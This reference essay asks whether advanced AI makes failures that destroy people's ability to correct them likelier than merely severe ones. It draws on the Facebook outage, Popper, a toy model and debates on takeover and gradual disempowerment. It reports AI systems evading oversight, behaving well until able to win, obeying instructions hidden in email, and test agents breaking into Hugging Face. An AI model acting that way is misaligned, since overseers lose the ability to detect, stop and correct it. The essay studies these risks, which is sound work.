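# Whether Advanced AI Makes Correction-Disabling Failures Likelier Than Merely Severe Ones

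## Severe failures and failures that disable correction

A correction-disabling failure damages the capacity to detect, explain, stop or repair it, whatever its immediate harm. A merely severe failure does great harm but leaves that capacity intact. Writers on the risks of advanced AI often discuss the two together because the scenarios that worry them most, such as an AI system that nobody can switch off, involve enormous harm that cannot be reversed. But great harm and the loss of the capacity for correction can also occur separately. People who can still fix a terrible failure will eventually end it, whereas people who have lost the means of fixing things are stuck with it and quite possibly with the next failure too. The question is therefore whether more capable AI shifts failures toward the correction-disabling kind.

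The capacity to correct has four parts. *Detection* is noticing that something has gone wrong. *Attribution* is establishing what caused the failure and who or what is responsible. *Authority* is the power, in law and in practice, to order a stop or a change. *Remedy* is the technical and practical ability to repair, restore or withdraw. Correction generally needs all four. For example, a hospital might notice that its dosing software has started to recommend the wrong amounts, trace the fault to an update and have a tested backup ready. If the contract lets only the vendor switch the software off, and the vendor can't be reached, the fault continues because the hospital lacks authority, even though it has the other three parts.

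Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use control theory to reach a similar list. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that anyone in control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Detection is part of sensing, remedy is part of intervening, and attribution and authority fall somewhere between the two. They also say that control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody, so one group can keep it while another loses it.

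When a failure involves an AI agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools and little human direction, investigators usually start from the transcript. The transcript records the agent's actions and, if someone has kept it, its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the methods that researchers are developing to manage systems whose behaviour conflicts with people's intentions.

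### Four combinations

Harm can be slight or great, and the capacity to correct can survive or not, which gives four combinations. All of them occur.

Some AI failures cause slight harm and leave people able to correct them. In one case, a user told Operator, an AI agent made by OpenAI, to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and the agent bought it without asking. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) count this among the events that people can stop with little or no difficulty.

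Political failures often cause great harm but leave the means of correction intact. A government wrecks the economy or blunders into a war, and voters remove it from office. The damage may last a generation, but the country could still change course.

When voters install a dictatorship that then ruins the country, the failure does great harm and also disables correction. In *From the archives*, a defence of democracy written for The Economist, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) remarks that people have voted for dictatorship, unlikely as that may seem when the vote is free.

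The remaining combination, slight harm with correction disabled, is the easiest to overlook because nothing draws attention to it. Facebook relied on an audit tool that was meant to check commands to its network and block dangerous ones, but a bug had disabled that safeguard. The bug did no visible harm until 4 October 2021, when somebody issued a dangerous command.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

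A private network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres, and engineers often take parts of it offline for maintenance. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports that during one such job, the system that manages the backbone sent a command meant only to measure available capacity. A faulty audit tool failed to block the command, which cut every backbone connection.

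Facebook's DNS servers, which turn a name like facebook.com into a network address, sit at sites that withdraw from the internet's routing system when they lose contact with the data centres. That is normally a sensible precaution. This time every site lost contact at once, so they all withdrew, and nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they still worked.

Facebook's own engineers couldn't reach much either. The usual way into the data centres ran over the networks that had just gone down, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools staff would normally use to investigate and resolve an outage (Facebook, 2021). The out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, was down as well, so the company sent people to the data centres. This was slow because the buildings are hard to get into and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access, according to the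 passage of Facebook's account that Chapman (2021) quotes in *FB Outage AAR I*, a post to a mailing list about network outages. The services were offline for more than five hours, according to CIR Magazine's *‘Maintenance error’ cause of Facebook outage*.

Detection was almost unaffected. Tens of millions of people noticed the outage, and Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* shows engineers at another company following the symptoms from outside. Facebook clearly had the authority to fix the problem, because it owned everything that had broken. Attribution was harder while the diagnostic tools were down, and it was later disputed. Facebook blamed a bug. Chapman thought that word was misleading because he considered the failure a process oversight, and the security consultant Fred Cohen told *Communications of the ACM* that all tools have bugs and that Facebook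 had been negligent in not building in redundancy.

Facebook's real loss was its ability to fix the outage. That loss was only partial and lasted an afternoon, because people could still reach the routers through the front door, which did not depend on the network. If the door locks had needed the same network, the outage would have lasted longer, even though the original command would have been no worse.

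Facebook had rehearsed other outages but never the loss of the whole backbone. My TechDecisions reports that Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice president of infrastructure, also conceded that measures against intruders had slowed the recovery, though he thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. He may well be right, but the example shows that a precaution against one kind of failure can make another kind harder to fix, and that people may not find this out until that other failure happens.

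### Popper and Deutsch on the means of correction

The idea that the means of correction deserve their own protection is much older than the worry about AI. Popper built a theory of democracy on it in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted to ask how to set up a state so that its people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and complained that political philosophers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule instead. In an essay first printed in *Der Spiegel* (1987), he divided states into two forms, those in which people can remove a government without bloodshed and those in which they can't, and thought the names hardly worth arguing over.

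Popper's view doesn't require elections to pick good governments. He doesn't claim that the majority is usually right, only that dismissal by majority vote is the best procedure found so far. But he holds that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law by which it can dismiss a government. Voters may therefore make almost any mistake, including very harmful ones, except one that stops them from correcting the others. He also objects to a benevolent dictator, because such a ruler would rob everyone else of responsibility, so the amount of harm is not his only test.

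He also thought that, even without a coup, voters could gradually lose the capacity to dismiss a government, and his example was proportional representation. It tends to produce coalitions, whose members share the blame, so voters cannot tell whom to punish. A party that loses votes may stay in office by finding a small ally. In the terms above, attribution and authority both weaken while elections continue as usual. This seems too harsh a verdict on proportional representation, since Denmark and Norway both elect their parliaments that way and Popper had praised both in Der Spiegel as very good examples of democracies. But the mechanism he describes could arise in any institution where responsibility is widely shared.

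David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who draws heavily on Popper, carried the idea from politics into ethics. He starts from fallibilism, the position that people can be mistaken in anything they think or do, which he sets out in Nautilus' *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013). If fallibilism is true, people will always need ways to find and fix mistakes they haven't yet noticed. The podcast episode *Ep 221* traces his rule against destroying the means of error correction to a dialogue between Socrates and the god Hermes in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch poses the rule as a question, asking, in the wording on the quotation site Quotewise, whether the imperative "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" might be the only moral imperative, with all other moral truths following from it.

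That is hard to accept as it stands, because a famine that kills millions is no less bad if parliament, the courts and the newspapers survive it intact. A weaker version seems right, though. People will keep making mistakes they cannot foresee, so whoever destroys the means of correction adds the harm from those later mistakes to the harm from the present one. How much this adds depends on what the means were for, and losing the ability to repair a music app matters less than a flood.

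### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

The AI literature discusses most of this under the heading of loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Published definitions differ on whether control must also be hard to regain. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, one of several that Stix and colleagues compare, refers only to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. On a literal reading, that covers an agent that deletes a company's database against instructions, even if the company regains control of the agent within the hour. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report set a much higher bar by requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

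The 2026 edition changed the wording to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, first divides his taxonomy into these two kinds of case. Extremely costly cases call for a plan to contain the system, make sure it can't start up again, and then rebuild. No response would work in impossible cases, so the only useful effort is prevention. He distinguishes harm from recoverability in a footnote, which notes that the impossible cases need not all end in extinction or even catastrophe. They would vary in severity, but all would involve lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very likely to persist for a very long time.

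Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation can turn a failure that would have been impossible to contain into one that is merely ruinous, for example if people keep a physical way to cut the power that no software can override. The Facebook outage fits this argument rather well. Whether a failure disables correction therefore depends on the backups and door locks as well as the AI system. He leaves detection and verification outside his scope, which is a limitation because a containment plan is of little use to people who don't know they need it.

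Stix and colleagues sort cases along two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is still unfolding, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall (standing the fallen ones up again doesn't count). They went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. Three categories came out of this:

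- Deviation, for mild events that are easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion. The figure comes from a threshold that the US government has used for national-level events, adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control, for events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the twelve scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control, for harm that is both maximal and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and all four are human extinction.

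The two scales can't separate severe failures from disabling ones, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. They explain that persistence is very hard to price, and they grant that the two are not always equivalent but judge them close enough for their scenarios. As a result, every scenario falls on the graph's diagonal. The graph has no place for a disaster that an engineer could halt in ten minutes, or for a failure that does little damage but that nobody can undo. This matters because they warn elsewhere in the same work that loss of control can be "a creeping problem", in which control is gone before any damage appears. If such a case were priced by its damage at that point, it would appear at the bottom left, among the mild failures.

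People can lose the ability to correct failures even when no AI system resists correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, where systems evade or undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that their own control weakens. Gruetzemacher's category of accidental cases similarly includes a society that depends on AI systems for so long that it forgets how to manage without them. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

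### Three readings of the question

The claim that AI makes correction-disabling failures more likely could mean that there will be more of them in total, that they will make up a larger share of all failures, or that they will outnumber merely severe failures. The last is the most literal reading of "likelier than merely severe ones".

Each of these similar-sounding claims can be true while the others are false, as a small model can illustrate. The model is original to this reference, and its numbers are chosen for convenience and are not real-world estimates.

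People may correct an ongoing failure, at a correction rate of *c* per day, or the failure may destroy their capacity to correct it, at a disabling rate of *d* per day. Whichever happens first determines the outcome. A failure that people correct within *T* days counts as minor, and one they correct later counts as merely severe, because it has had time to do great harm.

With constant rates, the chance that a failure is still unsettled after *t* days is exp(−(*c* + *d*)*t*). Whenever it does settle, the chance that disabling got there first is *d* divided by the sum of the two rates. Therefore

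- disabling share = *d* / (*c* + *d*)
- merely severe share = *c* / (*c* + *d*) × exp(−(*c* + *d*)*T*)

and the rest are minor. Take *c* = 0.2, *d* = 0.01 and *T* = 10 as a starting point. Then 4.8% of failures are disabling and 11.7% are merely severe. The table gives these shares along with what happens when some of the numbers change.

| Case | *c* | *d* | *T* (days) | Disabling | Merely severe |
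|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Correction 3 times faster | 0.6 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Correction 3 times faster, disabling 10 times faster | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 14.3% | 0.08% |
| Correction and harm both 3 times faster | 0.6 | 0.01 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 12.9% |
| All three 10 times faster | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.8% | 11.7% |

The second row shows a problem with the third reading. Suppose that AI helps people correct failures three times as fast and does nothing else. Disabling failures fall by about two thirds, but merely severe failures almost vanish, because hardly any failure now lasts ten days. Disabling failures then outnumber merely severe ones by more than seven to one, whereas before the change there were fewer than half as many disabling failures as merely severe ones. On the third reading, AI would have made disabling failures "likelier than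 merely severe ones", even though both kinds had become rarer. In this example the crossover comes early, once *c* reaches about 0.34.

The number of disabling failures can also rise while their share falls. At the starting point, 48 out of 1,000 failures are disabling, and faster correction lowers this to 16. But if people also use AI in many more places and the total number of failures rises to 4,000, about 66 are disabling, which is more than the original 48. The two effects cancel out when the total number of failures rises 2.9-fold.

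So the third reading is a poor guide on its own. The total matters most to the people who live through the failures, particularly if a large enough disabling failure could be the last one anyone is able to count. The share is the better measure of whether AI changes the character of failure, and it depends only on the ratio of *d* to *c*. It rises when AI multiplies the disabling rate by more than it multiplies the correction rate. In the third row of the table, for example, the disabling share triples even though the correction rate also triples. Much of the argument about AI and correction depends on which multiplier is larger.

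The model makes strong assumptions. It treats the correction rate and the disabling rate as constant, but both can change during a real failure. Nobody was going to fix the bug in Facebook's audit tool while it was invisible, so the correction rate was close to zero until the network went down, then rose sharply. When a fault gradually spreads into the backups, the disabling rate rises every day, and a late correction is worth much less than the formula suggests. The model also treats disabling as total and permanent, but Facebook got its tools back the same evening, so a fuller version would include recovery.

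Using a fixed *T* means assuming that all failures do harm at the same pace and become severe on the same day. This assumption doesn't affect the disabling share, because a failure counts as disabling whether or not it has done much harm yet. At the starting point, about 88% of disabling failures disable correction before day ten, while their harm is still slight, as with the audit bug.

If AI speeds up the harm too, *T* shrinks. In the fourth row, harm and correction both run three times faster, and merely severe failures return to 12.9% while disabling ones stay at 1.6%. Disabling failures no longer outnumber merely severe ones, although nothing about disabling has changed. When harm, correction and disabling all run ten times faster, every share returns to its starting value.

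That holds only if correction keeps up. Suppose harm and disabling run ten times faster while correction still requires a committee meeting, so that *c* stays at 0.2, *d* is 0.1 and *T* is one day. Then a third of all failures are disabling and about half are merely severe.

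## The case that AI shifts failures toward the disabling kind

People who think AI shifts failures toward the disabling kind worry partly about its speed, but mostly about its ability to damage the people, records and institutions that correct failures. On this view, when earlier technologies failed, people could correct them from outside. When a bridge collapses, it may kill people and block a river, but the engineers who investigate are usually somewhere else, with their drawings and inspection records intact. An AI agent with the wrong access could delete those records. A persuasive chatbot could mislead the investigators, and if their agency has replaced them with software, the fault may lie in that software.

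The contrast is better put as one of degree, since failures can disable the means of correction without AI. The Facebook outage took away the engineers' own tools, and governments used radio to hold on to power long before chatbots existed. But AI gives failures many more ways to disable correction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about culture. The printing press and the video camera changed how people spread ideas but still left the thinking to people, whereas AI could gradually take over the thinking too.

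Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the worry as a question at a conference in November 2026. Hindustan Times reports that he asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" The word "forever" makes this much harder. The capacity to correct has to survive every failure, but a single failure can end it. If the chance of such a failure were 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be only about 37%. (That figure is an illustration, and it assumes that people never get any better at prevention.)

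### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the most dramatic version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Much of it turns on alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want. Going by Transformer's *Book Review* and Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

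1. Companies are trying to build ever more intelligent AI systems, and more intelligence generally brings more power.
2. Nobody really understands how these systems work, and developers can't reliably control their goals.
3. A system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would be able to stop them from changing it or switching it off, and would have reason to.
4. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the decisive test of their methods is the first system that could win such a contest.
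5. People rarely solve hard technical problems without getting them wrong first.
6. Therefore the first failure of a sufficiently capable system will probably happen, and nobody will be in a position to try again.

Yudkowsky argues that people won't have a hundred years and unlimited retries to solve alignment, though he doesn't claim it would be impossible if they did. He gives the example of a small component of neural networks. Most researchers used a complicated, fragile version for decades before discovering that an extremely simple one worked much better. He expects the first critical attempt at alignment to rely on the equivalent of the fragile version.

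In this story, authority and remedy fail suddenly and together, because an order to shut the system down no longer works. Detection may have failed long before. A system that would lose an open conflict has a reason to behave well until it would win one, so people could watch it closely and see nothing wrong.

The main reply is that AI will improve gradually, which gives people plenty of practice on systems that can't yet overpower them. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in a review of the book, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself to far beyond human level almost overnight.) He thinks AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, which is fast but much slower than the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky once considered. People would first have to align or control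 a system slightly below human level, then that system would help them with the next one, and so on.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the further claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then. For example, he thinks researchers can study whether systems change their outward behaviour to look aligned, and can do so well before any system is dangerous enough for this to be fatal. He also thinks that checking research is generally much easier than producing it, so people could use alignment research done by AI systems.

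Christiano concedes, however, that there is a good chance an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. He also expects that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder, even if the scientific problem is not much worse.

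How much practice they get also depends on how long each step of the ladder lasts. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because adding ten times as much computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips. MacAskill's best guess, in a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. A committee that meets once a quarter would meet only four times during that progress. MacAskill puts the probability of a much larger jump at 10–20%.

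Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say that its argument doesn't need a sudden leap in AI ability. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the book's fictional scenario deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much until well after humanity has lost control. Clara Collier, who had criticised the book in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, replied under that post that the scenario still has an AI that wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape.

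Smooth progress in AI can still have abrupt consequences if it crosses a threshold. One participant in the discussion of *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* compares alignment to the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which either held back the hot gas or didn't. Another adds that developers can't easily test how a system would behave at the threshold, because it would be hard to convince a capable system that it could take over when it couldn't. A sceptic replies that nobody expects to solve car safety once and for all, and that the argument merely assumes AI systems will hide their intentions. The comparison with cars is reasonable up to a point, but car makers can improve gradually because a crash doesn't affect regulators or all the other cars. The two sides disagree about whether an AI failure would be similarly contained.

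Much of the remaining disagreement is about confidence. Supporters of the book say its critics misread it as calling present alignment work irrelevant, when it calls that work insufficient. MacAskill asks in reply how anyone can be so sure that all alignment work will be insufficient, including work done with the help of near-human AI. He calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1–40% as an example. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* similarly accepts that survival is uncertain and that developers are not on track to justify confidence in their systems, but does not accept the book's much stronger thesis.

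MacAskill seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. But AI can shift failures toward the disabling kind without making disaster nearly certain. Christiano himself describes a takeover as irreversible, and even a few percent chance of a failure that ends all correction would set AI apart from bridges and cars. Continuity adds correctable failures along the way. This makes disabling failures a smaller share of the total, but it reduces their number only if people learn from the correctable ones.

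### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control with no takeover and no decisive day. They set out their argument as six claims, which amount to this:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to function.
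3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both of these influences weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to influence the law.
6. If all of them drift at once, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

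No AI system has to seek power for any of this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues' most original claim is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped bring about public education and wider political rights. A state that could fund itself from taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to keep its citizens content. Harmful ideologies have likewise been limited so far by their dependence on human followers, and they might spread without that limit if AI systems could carry them instead.

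Authority is the part of correction that fails here. It fails slowly and may survive in law long after it has gone in practice. Voters might still dismiss a government, as Popper wanted, but any new government would depend on the same automated economy and would lose little by ignoring voters. Remedy weakens too, since firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over.

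Disempowerment is hard to detect because economic conditions may look good for a while. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. During relative disempowerment, the economy grows and looks healthy by the usual measures. They also present a simplified model of automation in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. In that model, the early rise in pay would mislead workers who relied on wages as a warning sign.

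Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, approves of including society in these scenarios but objects that the feedback in them only ever makes things worse, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, he argues, people would interpret what was happening, form coalitions and demand new policies. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

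There are already some signs of political resistance to AI. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway announced a declaration calling for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on systems that fail, according to Hindustan Times. The declaration is aimed at unsafe systems, though, and a system that passed every test could still replace the workers whose labour gives them influence.

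Jedlička is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies with an interest in replacing people will spend part of their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Timing also matters a lot, because a strike that is a serious threat while nobody can replace the workers might not be one ten years later. And resistance doesn't always protect the means of correction. Jedlička himself proposes that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social rupture, and one of his illustrations is a bank run, in which frightened customers bring down a sound bank. A panic like that could do as much damage to courts and parliaments as the technology would.

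The need for customers might also discourage companies from replacing workers, but each company can gain from doing so even if all of them together lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, while about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If wages disappeared, it seems much of that spending would too. But a company that replaces its staff saves their whole wage bill and loses only the small part of it that they spent on its own products.

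Kulveit and colleagues allow that people could still have money to spend from investments or a universal basic income. But someone who lives on a state payment has nothing comparable to a worker's power to withhold labour, so they might live comfortably for a long time without any secure influence.

Market pressure works better when a failure hurts the company that deployed the AI. Hindustan Times mentions reports that several US banks are restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop agents that exceed their authority. This is encouraging, and it protects the banks' own ability to correct failures. But no bank has a similar reason to protect its clerks' bargaining power. Political and market pressure are therefore good reasons to doubt that the drift would run to completion, but weaker reasons to think it wouldn't start.

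### Failures that weaken the response to themselves

Some failures damage the response that would have stopped them, which lets them grow and do more damage to it. This loop is sometimes known as a disempowerment spiral. HIV is a familiar case outside technology. The virus attacks the immune system that would otherwise fight it, and infections that used to be minor can then kill. Applied to AI, the argument goes:

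1. A failure can damage people's ability to notice it, to work out what to do about it, or to act together against it.
2. A weaker response lets the failure grow, which weakens the response further.
3. Beyond some point the response can't catch up, and this point usually comes well before the worst harm.
4. Organisations increasingly rely on AI for the noticing, advising and checking that their responses depend on.
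5. Therefore failures of AI are more likely to start a spiral than failures of technologies that leave those functions alone.

Some invented numbers show how the point of no return can come long before checkers become useless. Suppose a company's records gain 90 new errors a week and its checkers can fix 100. The checkers rely on the same records, so every ten errors in the backlog reduce the number they can fix each week by one. With a backlog of 50, they can fix 95 a week and will gradually clear it, but with a backlog of 150, they can fix only 85, so it keeps growing. The tipping point is a backlog of 100, though the checkers don't become useless until it reaches 1,000. At 150, they are still working at 85% of full capacity, so a manager might reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong.

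Any of the four parts of correction can be lost first in a spiral. The loss usually starts slowly and then speeds up, unlike the sudden loss that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, make a related claim about AI systems already in use. They think the most neglected failures look plausible, arise from several components at once, build up over time and "degrade correction", meaning that they weaken the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught them. They sort the dangers into five layers of what they call integrity, and the table gives an example from each. The last column matches these to the parts of correction, which their paper does not do.

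| Layer | What has to hold | Example of failure | Part most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The system represents evidence and uncertainty honestly | It cites documents that don't support its conclusion | Detection |
| Control | Permissions and instructions hold up under attack | It obeys an instruction that somebody hid in an email | Authority |
| Temporal | The system stays safe across sessions and updates | It stores false information and later treats it as established | Attribution |
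| Organisational | The institution can still audit, override and assign responsibility | Human reviewers lack the time or power to reject its advice | Authority |
| Ecosystem | The wider supply of information stays diverse and open to inspection | Models learn from the output of earlier models and lose rare cases | Detection |

Their clearest example of a loop is in the epistemic layer. They use the term *calibration debt* for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have independent reason to. Each satisfactory answer leads people to rely on the system a little more and check it less. Serious errors may be too rare to restore their caution, so the gap may first become visible in a high-stakes case. In the terms used here, the system's good record has weakened detection before the system has caused any harm.

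Kasneci and Kasneci also warn that a fix in one layer can cause trouble in another. For example, a system that looks up documents before it answers may get more facts right, but those documents can contain hidden instructions. Facebook's security measures similarly slowed its recovery.

They say explicitly that they offer a framework, not an estimate of how common these failures are, and their diagrams of risk building up over time are schematic. They do cite experiments on particular mechanisms, including some in which users accepted incorrect advice from AI. But a list of ways AI could weaken correction can't show that it usually does, or that the effect outweighs the benefit of the errors AI helps people catch.

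The same goes for spirals in general. Almost any disaster looks like a spiral in hindsight, because the people involved had less and less control as it got worse. Many failures instead provoke a stronger response, as when an air crash brings in investigators who had paid no attention to the airline. A spiral is also much easier to break from outside. The company in the example could bring in auditors who kept their own copies of the records, so errors in the company's copies wouldn't hinder them.

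Even relying on AI for checking could help. If better software let the company's checkers fix 120 errors a week instead of 100, and nothing else changed, the tipping point would rise from a backlog of 100 to 300.

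## The case that AI strengthens the capacity to correct

Correcting a failure is mostly cognitive work, such as reading records, spotting anomalies, tracing causes and writing fixes. People who can do this well are scarce and expensive, and much of the work therefore goes undone. If AI makes this work cheap, people can do far more of it, and the correction rate should rise.

AI can help with some parts of correction more than others. Detection and attribution are almost entirely cognitive, and authority is hardly cognitive at all. Remedy falls in between, because AI can write a repair for faulty software but somebody may still have to drive to a data centre to install it.

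By making investigation cheaper, AI should help most with faults that nobody is looking for. Organisations tend to investigate only after something has gone wrong, because checking everything in advance would cost too much. Nobody had much reason to pay an engineer to look for the bug in Facebook's audit tool, but an AI system could have tested the tool every night on simulated dangerous commands.

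People already use AI for some of this work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to work out what was going on. Mathew Ingram reports that outside investigators needed AI agents to analyse the hack.

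### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known version of the optimistic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because, like electricity and the internet, it may transform society but remains a tool that people can and should control. Their two most important claims for correction are that society adopts AI slowly enough for institutions to respond and that resilience is a better aim than restricting who can have the technology.

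In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them each have their own limits on how fast they can go. They reviewed about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Some 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it was used for at most 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings around it.

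The 2024 figures are now rather old. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that even Derek Thompson, a writer who disagrees with them about safety, accepts that AI has been slow to affect jobs. He points to unemployment below 5% and rising employment in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

Slow adoption helps correction because people can learn from failures while little depends on the system. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. The crash led to new circuit breakers,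 which halt trading when prices move too fast, so the market became better able to stop another one.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this learning doesn't always happen, and compare self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell which company is responsible, and companies with poor safety records have done badly. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo after losing its licence. Social media companies have faced much less pressure because it is hard to establish which harms their products cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. This is a large concession, since gradual disempowerment would clearly resemble social media. Slow change gives institutions time to respond, but it can also make the cause harder to identify.

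The essay *AI is not normal technology* raises a different objection. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, but whether institutions can keep up depends on the pace, and even a strange technology gives them time if it arrives slowly.

### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean acting before harm occurs so that people can limit the damage when it does. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models. They think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread, and would create single points of failure. Computer worms did so much damage in the 2000s partly because so many machines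 ran Microsoft Windows, and a world that relied on two or three AI models would be similarly vulnerable. Only those models' developers would have the deep access that safety research needs, so fewer people could notice a fault.

Resilience is close to the capacity to correct, but not identical. A town that rebuilds in the same place after every flood is resilient in one sense, without correcting anything. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system's existing structure, and adaptation, which may require changing it. Many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend do serve correction. Early warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory failure reports all help with detection, and the reports also help with attribution.

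Nobody yet knows how well such measures would work against advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to it as "uneven and largely untested". The report includes human-in-the-loop arrangements among these efforts. But Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of any system in which a person must approve every action, because they expect that either the person will approve actions without scrutiny or competitors will win with something less safe. They prefer audits, alarms that call for a person when something looks wrong, limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse.

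"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that some measures, including open releases of models, would increase resilience if AI is a normal technology but make a superintelligent system harder to control. It recommends pursuing these measures cautiously while being ready to change course. Open release fits badly with the rest of this plan, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A policy that values correction should treat open release as one of the hardest decisions to correct, even if the benefits turn out to justify it.

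### What changed after the incidents of 2026

On a slide for a talk about the original essay, Narayanan summed up preparations for catastrophic risk with "We have work to do but we're on track." In September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion and several similar incidents, he and Kapoor published a long reassessment, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in their newsletter.

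They write that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. That omission leaves a serious gap in the argument from slow adoption. In their original essay, they argued that the risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed at which the underlying methods improved hardly mattered. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so the long delay between invention and adoption did not protect the company.

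Narayanan and Kapoor also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they had predicted that market forces would be the main thing keeping people in control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, so its rapid progress in hacking surprised them.

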